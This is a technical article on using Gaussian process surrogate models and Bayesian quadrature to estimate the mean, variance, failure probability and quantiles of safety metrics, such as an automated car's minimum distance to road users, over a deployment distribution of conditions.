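# Estimating Expected Safety Metrics over Uncertain Deployment Conditions with Surrogate Models

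## The estimation problem and how a Gaussian process surrogate works

A safety metric is a number that scores how safely a system behaves under given conditions. For a self-driving car, it may be the smallest distance the car leaves to a cyclist; for an industrial controller, the share of running time outside the permitted limits; for a chatbot, a harm score for its answers. The score varies with the conditions, so to know how safe a system will be in use, a developer has to average the score over the conditions the system is likely to meet, or estimate how often it crosses a threshold. Either calculation takes many measurements, and each one may require a road test or hours of simulation. A surrogate model is a statistical model of the metric that reduces the number of measurements needed. An analyst fits it to a small number of real measurements, then evaluates it quickly as many times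 as the calculation requires.

Engineers first developed such methods to assess the reliability of structures. *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (Gong, Feng and Pan, 2022) describes their more recent use in testing automated vehicles. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a model that gives an uncertainty estimate with every prediction.

### The quantities to estimate

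Suppose a developer wants to assess a controller that drives a car through a town. The conditions $x$ of each encounter with other road users are the car's speed, the visibility and the noise level of the car's distance sensor. The metric $f(x)$ is the smallest distance, in metres, between the car and any other road user during the encounter. There is no known formula for $f$, so the developer can only set the conditions, run the encounter on a track or in a simulator, and measure the distance.

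Such conditions affect safety. In the driving simulations of *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), speeds above 30 km/h were consistently associated with smaller minimum distances. In low light and rain, the sensors sometimes detected pedestrians late, which led to sharp braking or late evasive manoeuvres.

The deployment distribution $p(x)$ describes how often each combination of conditions will occur in use. Draw conditions $X$ at random from $p$, and the metric becomes a random number, $Y = f(X)$. Its mean and variance are

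$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(Y) = \int \big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[Y]\big)^2\,p(x)\,dx,$$

and its distribution function gives the share of the deployment distribution on which the metric is at or below a level $t$:

$$F_Y(t) = P(Y \le t) = \int \mathbf{1}\{f(x) \le t\}\,p(x)\,dx.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 where the condition in braces holds and 0 elsewhere. If the developer counts any distance of half a metre or less as a failure, the failure probability is $P_F = F_Y(0.5)$. For a metric on which high values are bad, such as a harm score, failure means $f(x) > t$ and the probability is $1 - F_Y(t)$. The mean alone does not determine the failure probability. A controller that leaves 4 m on average may still pass within half a metre of somebody once in a thousand encounters.

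Gong and colleagues study a smaller version of this problem, in which a car cuts in ahead of an automated one. Here $x$ consists of the gap between the cars at that moment and its rate of change. The metric is the smallest gap while the automated car adjusts its speed. They take $p$ from recordings of ordinary driving and estimate the accident rate, defined as the probability that the metric falls below a threshold.

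### What direct sampling costs

The simplest way to estimate any of these quantities is to draw $n$ conditions from $p$, run the system under each, and average the results. The standard error of the estimated mean is the standard deviation of $Y$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If distances vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, 100 runs give a standard error of 0.15 m, and reducing it to 0.015 m takes 10,000 runs. That is often tolerable when estimating a mean.

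Failure probabilities are a good deal more expensive. Each run now contributes a 1 (failure) or a 0, and the variance of that contribution is $P_F(1 - P_F)$. Dividing the standard error by the probability itself gives the relative standard error,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - P_F}{n\,P_F}}.$$

Setting this error to 10% with $P_F = 0.001$ and solving for $n$ gives 99,900 runs, or about 100,000. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* that a probability of $10^{-r}$ needs about $10^{r+2}$ runs for a 10% error. *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (2025) points out that a probability of one in ten million needs around a billion runs.

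At ten minutes per simulated encounter, 100,000 runs take almost two years on one machine. Monteiro and colleagues mention industrial codes for which a single run needs several days of computing time. If the true failure probability is 0.001, a developer who stops at 1,000 runs has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures and therefore estimating the probability as zero.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. The analyst draws conditions from a distribution that favours likely failures, then reweights the results so that they still estimate $p$. Choosing a good distribution requires knowing roughly where the failures lie. A poor choice can leave a larger variance than plain sampling, as Renganathan and Booth (2026) note in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*. They use a surrogate to find the failure region and aim to use hundreds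 of runs where thousands are typical.

The direct sampling formulas above hold for any $f$ with finite variance, however jagged. But because direct sampling doesn't assume that $f$ is smooth, it wastes information. A run at 40 km/h should be informative about 41 km/h, and direct sampling doesn't use that information. A surrogate does, but it requires the analyst to assume something about how $f$ behaves between the tested conditions.

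### From prior to posterior

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Its defining property, which Broderick (2026) quotes in tutorial slides from the standard textbook by Rasmussen and Williams, is that the function's values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. An analyst specifies one by choosing two functions before any test. The prior mean $m_0(x)$ is a first guess at the metric, often just a constant. The kernel $k(x, x')$ is the prior covariance between the metric's values at two conditions, and a common choice is the squared exponential:

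$$k(x, x') = \sigma_0^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The parameter $\sigma_0$ sets how far the metric typically strays from the prior mean. The length scale $\ell$ sets how fast the correlation fades with distance. The correlation is 0.61 between conditions one length scale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Speed, visibility and sensor noise have different units and different effects, so analysts usually give each input its own length scale. *Gaussian Processes Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* (Li and Wang, 2025) lists alternatives to the squared exponential kernel, which produces very smooth functions. They include the Matérn kernels, whose extra parameter lets the analyst model functions with fewer derivatives.

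Two runs under identical conditions may give different distances, for instance because the sensor errors differ. The usual model of a test result is therefore $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\nu^2$, independent across tests. For a deterministic simulator, $\nu$ is zero in principle, though Li and Wang note that practitioners often keep a small value because it stabilises the computation.

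After $n$ tests at conditions $x_1, \dots, x_n$, ordinary conditioning of a joint Gaussian distribution yields the posterior. At any condition $x$, tested or not, $f(x)$ is Gaussian with mean and variance

$$m(x) = m_0(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \nu^2 I)^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m}_0),$$

$$s(x)^2 = k(x, x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \nu^2 I)^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the list of results, $\mathbf{m}_0$ is the list of prior means at the tested conditions, $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between tested conditions, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ is the list of kernel values between $x$ and each tested condition, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first formula takes the prior mean at $x$ and adds a weighted sum of the differences between the results and their prior means. Tests that correlate strongly with $x$ tend to get the most weight. The second formula takes the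 prior variance at $x$ and subtracts the part explained by the tests.

An example with a single test illustrates both. Speed is the only condition, the prior mean is 5 m, $\sigma_0 = 2$ m, $\ell = 10$ km/h, and there is no noise. The developer runs one encounter at 30 km/h. The table gives the posterior for two possible results, 3 m and 7 m.

| Speed | Posterior mean after a result of 3 m | Posterior mean after a result of 7 m | Posterior standard deviation, either result |
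|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 3.00 m | 7.00 m | 0 m |
| 40 km/h | 3.79 m | 6.21 m | 1.59 m |
| 50 km/h | 4.73 m | 5.27 m | 1.98 m |
| 60 km/h | 4.98 m | 5.02 m | 2.00 m |

Near the test, the estimate stays close to the test result. Three length scales away, it has returned to the prior mean, with the prior's full uncertainty. If the test had noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the posterior mean at 30 km/h after a 3 m result would be 3.12 m instead of 3 m, with a remaining standard deviation of 0.49 m.

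The last column is the same for both results, and this holds in general. The results $\mathbf{y}$ appear in the formula for $m(x)$ but not in the formula for $s(x)^2$, as *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) also notes. With the kernel parameters fixed, posterior variance depends on where the developer tested, not on the results, so the developer can work out before the first run how much uncertainty a planned set of tests would leave. The weakness is that $s(x)$ does not grow when neighbouring tests return very different distances, even though this suggests that the metric is much rougher than the analyst assumed.

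### Fitting the kernel parameters

What lets the data influence $s(x)$ is the choice of kernel parameters. Analysts seldom know $\sigma_0$, $\ell$ and $\nu$ in advance, and the standard remedy is maximum likelihood: pick the values under which the observed results would have been most probable. With $\Sigma = K + \nu^2 I$ and $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m}_0$, this amounts to minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{r}^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mathbf{r} + \tfrac{1}{2} \log |\Sigma|.$$

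The first term is large when the results are implausible under the chosen parameters. The second, in which $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of the matrix, penalises parameters that would make almost any results plausible. If two tests a few km/h apart give very different distances, the fit moves towards a shorter length scale or a larger noise variance, either of which leaves more uncertainty at untested speeds. Li and Wang also describe leave-one-out cross-validation, in which the analyst predicts each result from all the others and keeps the parameters that predict best.

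Once an analyst refits the parameters as results come in, the posterior variance depends on the observed values, as *Learning a Spatial Field in Minimum Time with a Team of Robots* (2019) observes, so a plan made before testing may need revision. Analysts commonly then put the fitted parameters into the formulas for $m$ and $s$ as though they were known exactly. After ten or twenty tests the parameters are still uncertain, and $s(x)$ does not include that uncertainty.

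### Two uncertainties that are easy to confuse

This problem involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the variation in distance to other road users that comes from varying conditions, such as how dark the street is and how fast the cars are moving. $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ measures this variation, which would remain even if the developer knew $f$ perfectly. Epistemic uncertainty is the developer's ignorance of $f$ at untested conditions. $s(x)^2$ measures this ignorance, and it is the only one of the two uncertainties that more tests reduce.

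Suppose the true distances have a mean of 4 m and a standard deviation of 1.5 m. Twenty tests and a surrogate might locate the mean to within 0.6 m, and two hundred tests to within 0.1 m. More tests would also improve the estimate of the standard deviation, but only a better controller, or a restriction on where and when the car drives, would reduce the standard deviation itself. A reported average distance of "4 m, plus or minus 0.1" therefore does not mean that the car keeps 3.9 m from everyone. The failure probability is likewise a fixed property of the controller and the town, while an interval around its estimate, say from 0.0005 to 0.002, reflects uncertainty that more tests can reduce.

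*Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) treats the randomness in a surrogate purely as reducible uncertainty about a fixed $f$, and requires that it be kept separate from the noise of individual runs. When tests are noisy, $f(x)$ is the average distance over repeated runs under conditions $x$. The failure probability defined above is therefore the share of conditions whose *average* distance is too small, which can be lower than the share of individual encounters that fail. To estimate the latter, a developer has to add the noise back before applying the threshold.

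The distinction also depends on how the analyst sets up the problem, and Li and Wang call it ambiguous and even subjective. If the analyst leaves the colour of a pedestrian's clothing out of $x$, its effect appears as noise between otherwise identical runs. If the analyst includes the colour in $x$, its effect is part of $f$, and the developer can learn about it from tests.

### Other surrogates, and why Gaussian processes dominate

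Models other than GPs can also serve as surrogates. Polynomial chaos, for example, represents the metric as a sum of polynomials suited to the input distribution. *GAS* (2022) applies it to complete autonomous vehicle systems, including perception, control and vehicle dynamics, to estimate the probability that the vehicle reaches an unsafe state in five scenarios. Gong and colleagues list vehicle-testing studies that use nearest-neighbour averages and boosted decision trees, and Moran and Morato (2026), in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis*, add neural networks to these alternatives.

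GPs are nevertheless the "predominant choice", according to *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Booth and Renganathan, 2024). The main reason is $s(x)$, which comes from the same short calculation as the prediction. Moran and Morato stress that it can directly guide the choice of the next test. A Gaussian posterior is also easy to integrate, and Bayesian quadrature uses this to obtain the expected metric and a variance for it. GPs also predict well from little data when the relation between inputs and output is fairly smooth and the noise is low, conditions under which the textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* calls them "nearly unbeatable".

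The standard kernels depend only on the difference between two conditions, so the same length scale applies everywhere. Booth and Renganathan warn that GPs with these kernels cannot accurately model surfaces with abrupt transitions between regimes. A controller that switches to emergency braking above some closing speed could easily produce such a transition in a safety metric. For these cases, Booth and Renganathan suggest deep Gaussian processes, which pass the inputs through one or more further GP layers that stretch and compress the input space before the final prediction, but require much more computation.

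## Computing the mean, variance and distribution of the metric from the surrogate

A fitted Gaussian process gives an estimate $m(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$ for each condition separately. The mean, variance and failure probability of the metric depend on all conditions at once, so an analyst also has to know how the surrogate's errors at different conditions go together. The posterior covariance describes this:

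$$c(x, x') = k(x, x') - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \nu^2 I)^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}(x').$$

At $x' = x$ it equals $s(x)^2$. A positive value for two different speeds means that if the surrogate overestimates the distance at one, it probably overestimates the distance at the other.

### The expected metric

Write $\bar f = \int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx$ for the expected metric. An integral is a limit of weighted sums, and weighted sums of jointly Gaussian values are Gaussian, so the posterior for $\bar f$ is Gaussian too. Its mean is the integral of the posterior mean:

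$$\bar m = \int m(x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

The error of this estimate is $\int (f(x) - m(x))\,p(x)\,dx$. Writing the square of the error as a double integral and taking the posterior expectation inside gives the variance:

$$V = \iint c(x, x')\,p(x)\,p(x')\,dx\,dx'.$$

This method is called Bayesian quadrature. Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), in *Bayesian Quadrature*, credit the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Anthony O'Hagan with popularising it from the late 1980s. O'Hagan (1991), in *Bayes-Hermite quadrature*, derived the posterior of the integral for the slightly more general case where the prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ is unknown. The posterior is then a t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian.

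Substituting the formula for $m(x)$ shows what the method does with the test results:

$$\bar m = \int m_0(x)\,p(x)\,dx + \mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m}_0), \qquad \mathbf{w} = (K + \nu^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{z}, \qquad z_i = \int k(x, x_i)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

The estimate is a weighted sum of the results, as in direct sampling, but the weights are no longer all $1/n$. A test that correlates with many likely conditions tends to get a large weight, while two tests at nearly the same speed share one weight between them. The variance becomes

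$$V = \iint k(x, x')\,p(x)\,p(x')\,dx\,dx' - \mathbf{z}^\top (K + \nu^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{z}.$$

If the kernel parameters are fixed, the weights and $V$, like $s(x)^2$, do not depend on the test results. O'Hagan used this to choose in advance the test points that minimise the variance of the integral.

O'Hagan also compared his rules with Gauss-Hermite quadrature, the classical method for averaging over a normal distribution. He generated 500 random mixtures of two normal densities, each with a true integral of 1. With five evaluations, the classical rule had a root mean squared error of 0.0338. The errors of the Bayesian rules ranged from 0.0086 to 0.0237, depending on the assumed smoothness and prior mean. He warned that such comparisons can be misleading for other kinds of problems.

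### Why V is smaller than the pointwise variances

The average pointwise variance, $\int s(x)^2\,p(x)\,dx$, is the average of $c(x, x')$ over conditions paired with themselves, whereas $V$ is the average of $c(x, x')$ over all pairs. Most pairs lie some distance apart, often with tests between them, so their errors are only weakly related. The surrogate may be 1 m too high at one speed and 1 m too low at another, and these errors cancel in the average.

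$V$ is at most the average pointwise variance, and equals it only if the error is the same at every condition. The two are close when most of the uncertainty is about the metric's overall level, for example because the analyst assumed a very long length scale and ran one noisy test.

We can work a small case by hand. Let $x$ be a single condition, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and suppose the developer knows that $f(0) = 0$. The prior mean is zero and the kernel is $k(x, x') = \min(x, x')$. This kernel is the covariance of Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over non-overlapping intervals are independent, each with variance equal to the length of its interval. The developer measures $f$ without noise at $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$.

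Between neighbouring measurements, the posterior mean is the straight line that joins them. The estimate $\bar m$ is therefore the area under these lines, which the trapezoidal rule computes. Mahsereci and Karvonen mention this connection as one reason the kernel is important.

Let $h = 1/n$ be the spacing, and let $u$ and $v$ be the distances of two conditions from the left end of the same interval, with $u \le v$. The posterior covariance between them is $u(h - v)/h$. Across different intervals it is zero. Setting $v = u$ gives the pointwise variance $u(h-u)/h$, which is largest in the middle of the interval and zero at both ends. Integrating over one interval gives

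$$\int_0^h \frac{u(h-u)}{h}\,du = \frac{h^2}{6}, \qquad \int_0^h\!\!\int_0^h \left(\min(u,v) - \frac{uv}{h}\right)du\,dv = \frac{h^3}{3} - \frac{h^3}{4} = \frac{h^3}{12}.$$

There are $n$ intervals, so

$$\int s(x)^2\,p(x)\,dx = \frac{1}{6n}, \qquad V = \frac{1}{12n^2}.$$

The average pointwise variance falls as $1/n$, and $V$ falls as $1/n^2$. More measurements shorten each interval, which reduces the errors, and create more intervals with independent errors that can cancel.

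| Measurements $n$ | Typical pointwise standard deviation, $\sqrt{1/(6n)}$ | Standard deviation of the expected metric, $\sqrt{V}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.289 |
| 4 | 0.204 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 0.129 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.003 |

For $n = 1$ and a result of $f(1) = 1$, the posterior mean is the line $m(x) = x$. The expected metric is then 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.289.

Direct sampling does worse on this problem. Functions drawn from the Brownian prior have an average variance of $1/6$ over the conditions, so averaging $n$ randomly chosen measurements leaves an error variance of $1/(6n)$. At $n = 100$, its standard error is 0.041, compared with 0.003 for the surrogate. The surrogate's advantage holds on average over metrics that behave like Brownian paths. For a single fixed metric, how large the error can be depends on how well the kernel suits that metric.

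### The variance of the metric

The developer may also want $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, which for a known metric equals $\int f(x)^2\,p(x)\,dx - \bar f^{\,2}$. The surrogate leaves both terms uncertain. The posterior expectation of $f(x)^2$ is $m(x)^2 + s(x)^2$, because the expected square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. By the same rule, the posterior expectation of $\bar f^{\,2}$ is $\bar m^2 + V$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

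$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y)\big] = \mathrm{Var}_p(m) + \int s(x)^2\,p(x)\,dx - V,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_p(m)$ is the variance of the posterior mean over the deployment distribution.

A common shortcut is to treat $m$ as if it were the metric. The analyst draws, say, 100,000 conditions from $p$, evaluates $m$ at each and computes the variance of the outputs. This converges to the first term alone. The other two terms together are never negative, because $V$ cannot exceed the average pointwise variance, so the shortcut understates the spread on average, however many conditions the analyst draws. The posterior mean is a best guess, and it leaves out rises and dips in the true metric that the tests did not reveal and that add to its variance.

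In the Brownian example with one measurement, the shortcut gives the variance of $x$ on $[0,1]$, which is $1/12$ or 0.083. The full formula gives $1/12 + 1/6 - 1/12 = 1/6$, or 0.167, twice as large. With ten measurements, the difference falls to 0.016. These are averages over the posterior; if the true metric were exactly the straight line, the shortcut would be correct.

Haylock and O'Hagan (1996) first derived the posterior mean and variance of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. O'Hagan, Kennedy and Oakley (1999) built on this work to develop a Bayesian treatment of expensive computer models with uncertain inputs. In *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis of complex models*, Oakley and O'Hagan (2004) extended the approach to the share of the variance due to each input and corrected the 1996 expression for $V$.

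Oakley and O'Hagan apply the three-term formula to main effects. The main effect of an input, such as speed, is the amount by which the average output changes when that input is fixed at a given value. Main effects average to zero by definition, so the last term vanishes. They warn that plotting the posterior mean of each main effect can mislead readers about which inputs matter most, because the plot omits the second term. Ignoring that term is safe when the posterior variance is small at almost all conditions, but they say this is not usually the case in practice.

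They tested the method on an artificial function of 15 inputs whose true variance shares they could calculate. From 250 runs, they estimated that interactions between inputs caused 29% of the variance, and the true value was 28%. For the five most influential inputs, the standard error of each share was about one percentage point. The sampling method they compared it with needed 15,360 runs for the same precision. However, the function consisted of linear terms, sines, cosines and products, which are all very smooth, so it suited their squared exponential kernel.

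It is also possible to overstate the spread. Suppose the analyst draws a condition from $p$, then draws a value at that condition from the Gaussian with mean $m(x)$ and variance $s(x)^2$, and repeats this many times. The pooled values have variance

$$\mathrm{Var}_p(m) + \int s(x)^2\,p(x)\,dx,$$

which exceeds the expected variance of the metric by $V$. In the Brownian example it is 0.25. The excess arises because the pooled values also include the analyst's uncertainty about the metric's average level, which does not vary from one encounter to the next.

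The pooled variance is suited to a different problem, where the goal is to find the total uncertainty about one future value, so both sources of uncertainty should be included. Mohammadi, Challenor and Goodfellow (2018), in *Emulating dynamic non-linear simulators using Gaussian processes*, use it when predicting a system one time step at a time, with each prediction becoming an uncertain input to the next.

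### The distribution function and failure probabilities

At a given condition $x$, the surrogate assigns a probability to the event that the metric is at or below a level $t$. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, that probability is $\Phi\big((t - m(x))/s(x)\big)$. Averaging it over the deployment distribution gives the posterior mean of the distribution function:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}\big[F_Y(t)\big] = \int \Phi\!\left(\frac{t - m(x)}{s(x)}\right) p(x)\,dx.$$

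Setting $t$ to the failure threshold gives the expected failure probability. At a point tested without noise, where $s(x) = 0$, the integrand is 1 if the result is at or below $t$ and 0 otherwise.

*Bayesian Inference for the Uncertainty Distribution of Computer Model Outputs* (Oakley and O'Hagan, 2002) derives the posterior mean and variance of the distribution function. Its example is a model of the radiation dose people receive from ingesting radioactive iodine. *Response probability distribution estimation of expensive computer simulators* (Dang, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas in the form used here.

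The mean-only shortcut replaces $\Phi$ with a yes or no answer: a condition counts as a failure if $m(x) \le t$. In the Brownian example with one measurement, let failure mean $f(x) \le 0$. The posterior mean $m(x) = x$ is positive everywhere except at the single point $x = 0$, so the shortcut puts the failure probability at zero. The full formula gives

$$\int_0^1 \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{x}{1-x}}\right)dx \approx 0.172.$$

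After one measurement, the developer should thus expect about 17% of conditions to fail, although the shortcut gives 0%. The shortcut can also overestimate the failure rate. If $m(x)$ is slightly below the threshold over a wide range of conditions, the shortcut counts the whole range as failing, while the full formula counts little more than half of it.

The posterior mean of the failure probability requires only $m$ and $s$, but its posterior variance also depends on the covariance. For each pair of conditions, the analyst has to compute the probability that both fail, then average over all pairs. Dang and colleagues avoid this double integral with an upper limit on the posterior standard deviation, obtained by assuming the strongest possible correlation between conditions:

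$$\int \sqrt{\Phi\!\left(\frac{t - m(x)}{s(x)}\right)\Phi\!\left(-\frac{t - m(x)}{s(x)}\right)}\;p(x)\,dx.$$

In the example this limit is 0.31. One measurement therefore leaves the failure probability of 0.172 very uncertain, as one would expect.

### Quantiles from simulated functions

Finding a quantile is the reverse problem. The developer fixes a share of encounters, say 5%, and looks for the distance the car falls below in that share. *Estimating percentiles of uncertain computer code outputs* (Oakley, 2004) explains why reading this distance off the averaged distribution function gives a different quantity. The averaged function describes the pooled values, which mix variation between conditions with uncertainty about the metric. An analyst could compute its percentiles to any precision without running another test and still not know the percentile of the real metric.

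Oakley instead simulates whole functions. The analyst chooses a set of extra conditions and draws values for all of them jointly from the posterior, with their covariances. The analyst then treats these values as further test results and recomputes the posterior mean. This gives one simulated version of the metric across all conditions, which is consistent with the real tests and quick to evaluate. The analyst evaluates it on a large sample from $p$ and records the quantile. Repeating the process, say 1,000 times, gives 1,000 quantiles. Their median is an estimate of the true quantile, and their spread shows how uncertain that estimate is. The same simulated functions also give a posterior distribution for the variance or the failure probability.

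The extra conditions are needed because drawing values directly at thousands of sampled conditions is numerically unreliable. Many of those conditions lie so close together that their covariance matrix is nearly impossible to invert. Oakley notes that the number of extra conditions can grow rapidly with the number of inputs, which limits the method to problems with few inputs.

For the Brownian example with one measurement, the three ways of sampling the surrogate give these results:

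| What the analyst samples | Variance of the metric | Share of conditions at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior mean only | 0.083 | 0 |
| A separate value at each condition | 0.250 | 0.172 |
| Whole functions | 0.167 on average | 0.172 on average |

Drawing the surrogate's value independently at each condition gives the right average failure probability, because the average does not depend on the covariances between conditions. But it gives the wrong variance, and with a large sample of conditions each repetition produces nearly the same answer, so the repetitions do not show how uncertain that answer is.

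Oakley tested his method on a model that predicts how much storage a sewer overflow needs to meet environmental standards. He treated four of the model's inputs as uncertain and found by brute force that the true 95th percentile was 1,142 units. After 16 runs, his estimate was 1,159, with a 95% interval from 1,071 to 1,255. He then used the simulated functions to find inputs likely to produce outputs near the percentile, and placed eight more runs there. The estimate moved to 1,150.5 and the interval narrowed to between 1,122 and 1,172. Direct sampling with 1,000 runs gave a wider interval, from 1,103 to 1,183. The problem was favourable because the output rose or fell steadily with each input. Also, a single interval that contains the true value is weak evidence about coverage.

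*Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Efficient Estimation of Structural Response Distributions* (Flovik, Winter and Agrell, 2025) estimates a similar quantity, the 100th highest load on a marine structure in 25 years of weather. Repeating the calculation 100 times with the simulator took about 22 million runs. The paper's surrogates predict the distribution of loads within each hour from the wave height, wave period and wind speed. Compared with the simulator's result, one version's estimate was slightly too low and another's was too high.

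Flovik and colleagues appear to sample the surrogates separately for each hour. If the draws are independent, the surrogates' errors cancel out over the 219,000 hours, even though similar storms should share errors. The interval for the 100th highest load is then too narrow.

### Closed forms and sampling

All these formulas contain integrals, and O'Hagan warned in 1991 of an "infinite regress" if computing one integral requires several others. For the expected metric, some combinations of kernel and deployment distribution avoid this. The best known is a squared exponential kernel with normally distributed conditions, which both O'Hagan and the 2004 paper by Oakley and O'Hagan use. With one condition, distributed normally with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$,

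$$z_i = \frac{\sigma_0^2\,\ell}{\sqrt{\ell^2 + \tau^2}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_i - \mu)^2}{2(\ell^2 + \tau^2)}\right), \qquad \iint k(x,x')\,p(x)\,p(x')\,dx\,dx' = \frac{\sigma_0^2\,\ell}{\sqrt{\ell^2 + 2\tau^2}}.$$

We can apply these formulas to the earlier driving example, in which the prior mean was 5 m, $\sigma_0$ was 2 m, $\ell$ was 10 km/h and a single noise-free test at 30 km/h returned 3 m. Suppose speeds in the town have a mean of 35 km/h and a standard deviation of 10 km/h. The test then gets a weight of 0.66, and the expected distance is $5 - 0.66 \times 2 \approx 3.67$ m. $V$ is 0.54 m², so the standard deviation of the expected distance is 0.74 m, compared with a typical pointwise standard deviation of 1.37 m.

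The variance of the distance also has a closed form here. The shortcut gives 0.36 m², and the full formula gives $0.36 + 1.88 - 0.54 \approx 1.69$ m², nearly five times as much. With a single test, most of the expected variation in distance lies at speeds where the surrogate's prediction is still very uncertain.

For most other combinations, the analyst samples conditions from $p$ and averages $m(x)$ and $s(x)^2$ over them, and $c(x, x')$ over pairs of them. This takes no further tests of the real system. Sampling adds error, but the analyst can make it negligible with more draws, whereas only more tests reduce $V$. If the deployment distribution is a list of recorded encounters, the integrals are finite sums that the analyst can compute exactly. The distribution function has no convenient closed form even with a squared exponential kernel and normal conditions, so Dang and colleagues use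 sampling to compute both its posterior mean and their limit on its standard deviation.

Mahsereci and Karvonen say the main practical obstacles to Bayesian quadrature are the integrals $z_i$ and the computation needed to solve $n$ linear equations. They accept that the method will never be as general as direct sampling. Convergence results also require assumptions about the metric, and the sources they cite for these results include *Probabilistic Integration* (Briol et al., 2019).

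Many safety metrics are bounded, but a Gaussian posterior gives some probability to values outside the bounds, such as a negative distance or a violation rate above 1. Mahsereci and Karvonen's definition of Bayesian quadrature therefore includes methods that model a transformed metric. For example, an analyst could fit the Gaussian process to the logarithm of the distance, which keeps every predicted distance positive. The posterior for the expected metric is then no longer Gaussian, and the formulas for $\bar m$ and $V$ no longer apply. If $m(x)$ and $s(x)$ now refer to the logarithm, the expected distance at $x$ is $\exp\big(m(x) + s(x)^2/2\big)$. An analyst who uses $\exp(m(x))$ instead will underestimate the average distance and misjudge its spread.

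## When the surrogate's uncertainty bounds the error in the moments

The formulas for $V$ and $s(x)$ give numbers for any metric, even one that the kernel suits badly. Those numbers limit the real error only under further assumptions, of which three versions are in use. A credible interval assumes that the prior describes the metric correctly. A worst-case bound assumes a limit on the metric's size and roughness. A uniform band assumes that the metric differs from the posterior mean by at most a stated multiple of $s(x)$ at every condition.

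### Credible intervals

Suppose the metric really is a draw from the Gaussian process prior, with the kernel parameters and noise variance that the analyst used. The posterior for the expected metric $\bar f$ is then Gaussian, and

$$P\big(|\bar f - \bar m| \le 1.96\sqrt V \;\big|\; \text{data}\big) = 0.95.$$

This is a probability over functions. Of the metrics that the prior could produce and that agree with the test results, 95% have an average inside the interval. In the Brownian example with ten measurements, the half-width of the interval is 0.057. The interval gives no guarantee for a particular metric that the prior makes very improbable.

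The posterior for the distribution function is not Gaussian. The previous section gave a limit on its standard deviation, from Dang and colleagues, which follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Write $I(x) = \mathbf{1}\{f(x) \le t\}$, and $q(x) = \Phi\big((t - m(x))/s(x)\big)$ for the posterior probability that $I(x) = 1$. The posterior variance is the average covariance between these indicators:

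$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{post}}\big[F_Y(t)\big] = \iint \mathrm{Cov}\big(I(x), I(x')\big)\,p(x)\,p(x')\,dx\,dx'.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $I(x)$ is $\sqrt{q(x)(1 - q(x))}$, so the double integral is at most the square of $\int \sqrt{q(x)(1 - q(x))}\,p(x)\,dx$, and this single integral is the limit on the posterior standard deviation. In the Brownian example with one measurement, the limit was 0.31 and the exact posterior standard deviation is 0.18.

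Dang and colleagues use the limit to decide when to stop testing. They divide it by the estimated probability, both for $F_Y(t)$ and for $1 - F_Y(t)$, and stop when the larger ratio is below 0.20 at every level they examine, twice in a row. Until then, they run the next test where the integrand, including the factor $p(x)$, is largest. If the prior is right, the rule tends to run more tests than necessary, but a wrong prior can make it stop far too early.

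An analyst can use Chebyshev's inequality to turn a variance into an interval without knowing the shape of the posterior. By this inequality, a random quantity lies within $1/\sqrt\alpha$ standard deviations of its mean with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. For a 95% interval, that is about 4.5 standard deviations.

Sorokin and Rao (2023), in *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes*, derive an interval for the failure probability by a different route. Take failure to mean $f(x) \le t$, and let $\hat P$ be the mean-only shortcut's estimate, the share of conditions with $m(x) \le t$. The surrogate misclassifies condition $x$ with probability $e(x) = \min\{q(x), 1 - q(x)\}$. The error of $\hat P$ cannot exceed the share of conditions that the surrogate misclassifies, so

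$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}\,|P_F - \hat P| \le \int e(x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\alpha$ times its mean with probability at most $\alpha$. Hence, with posterior probability at least $1 - \alpha$,

$$|P_F - \hat P| \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\int e(x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

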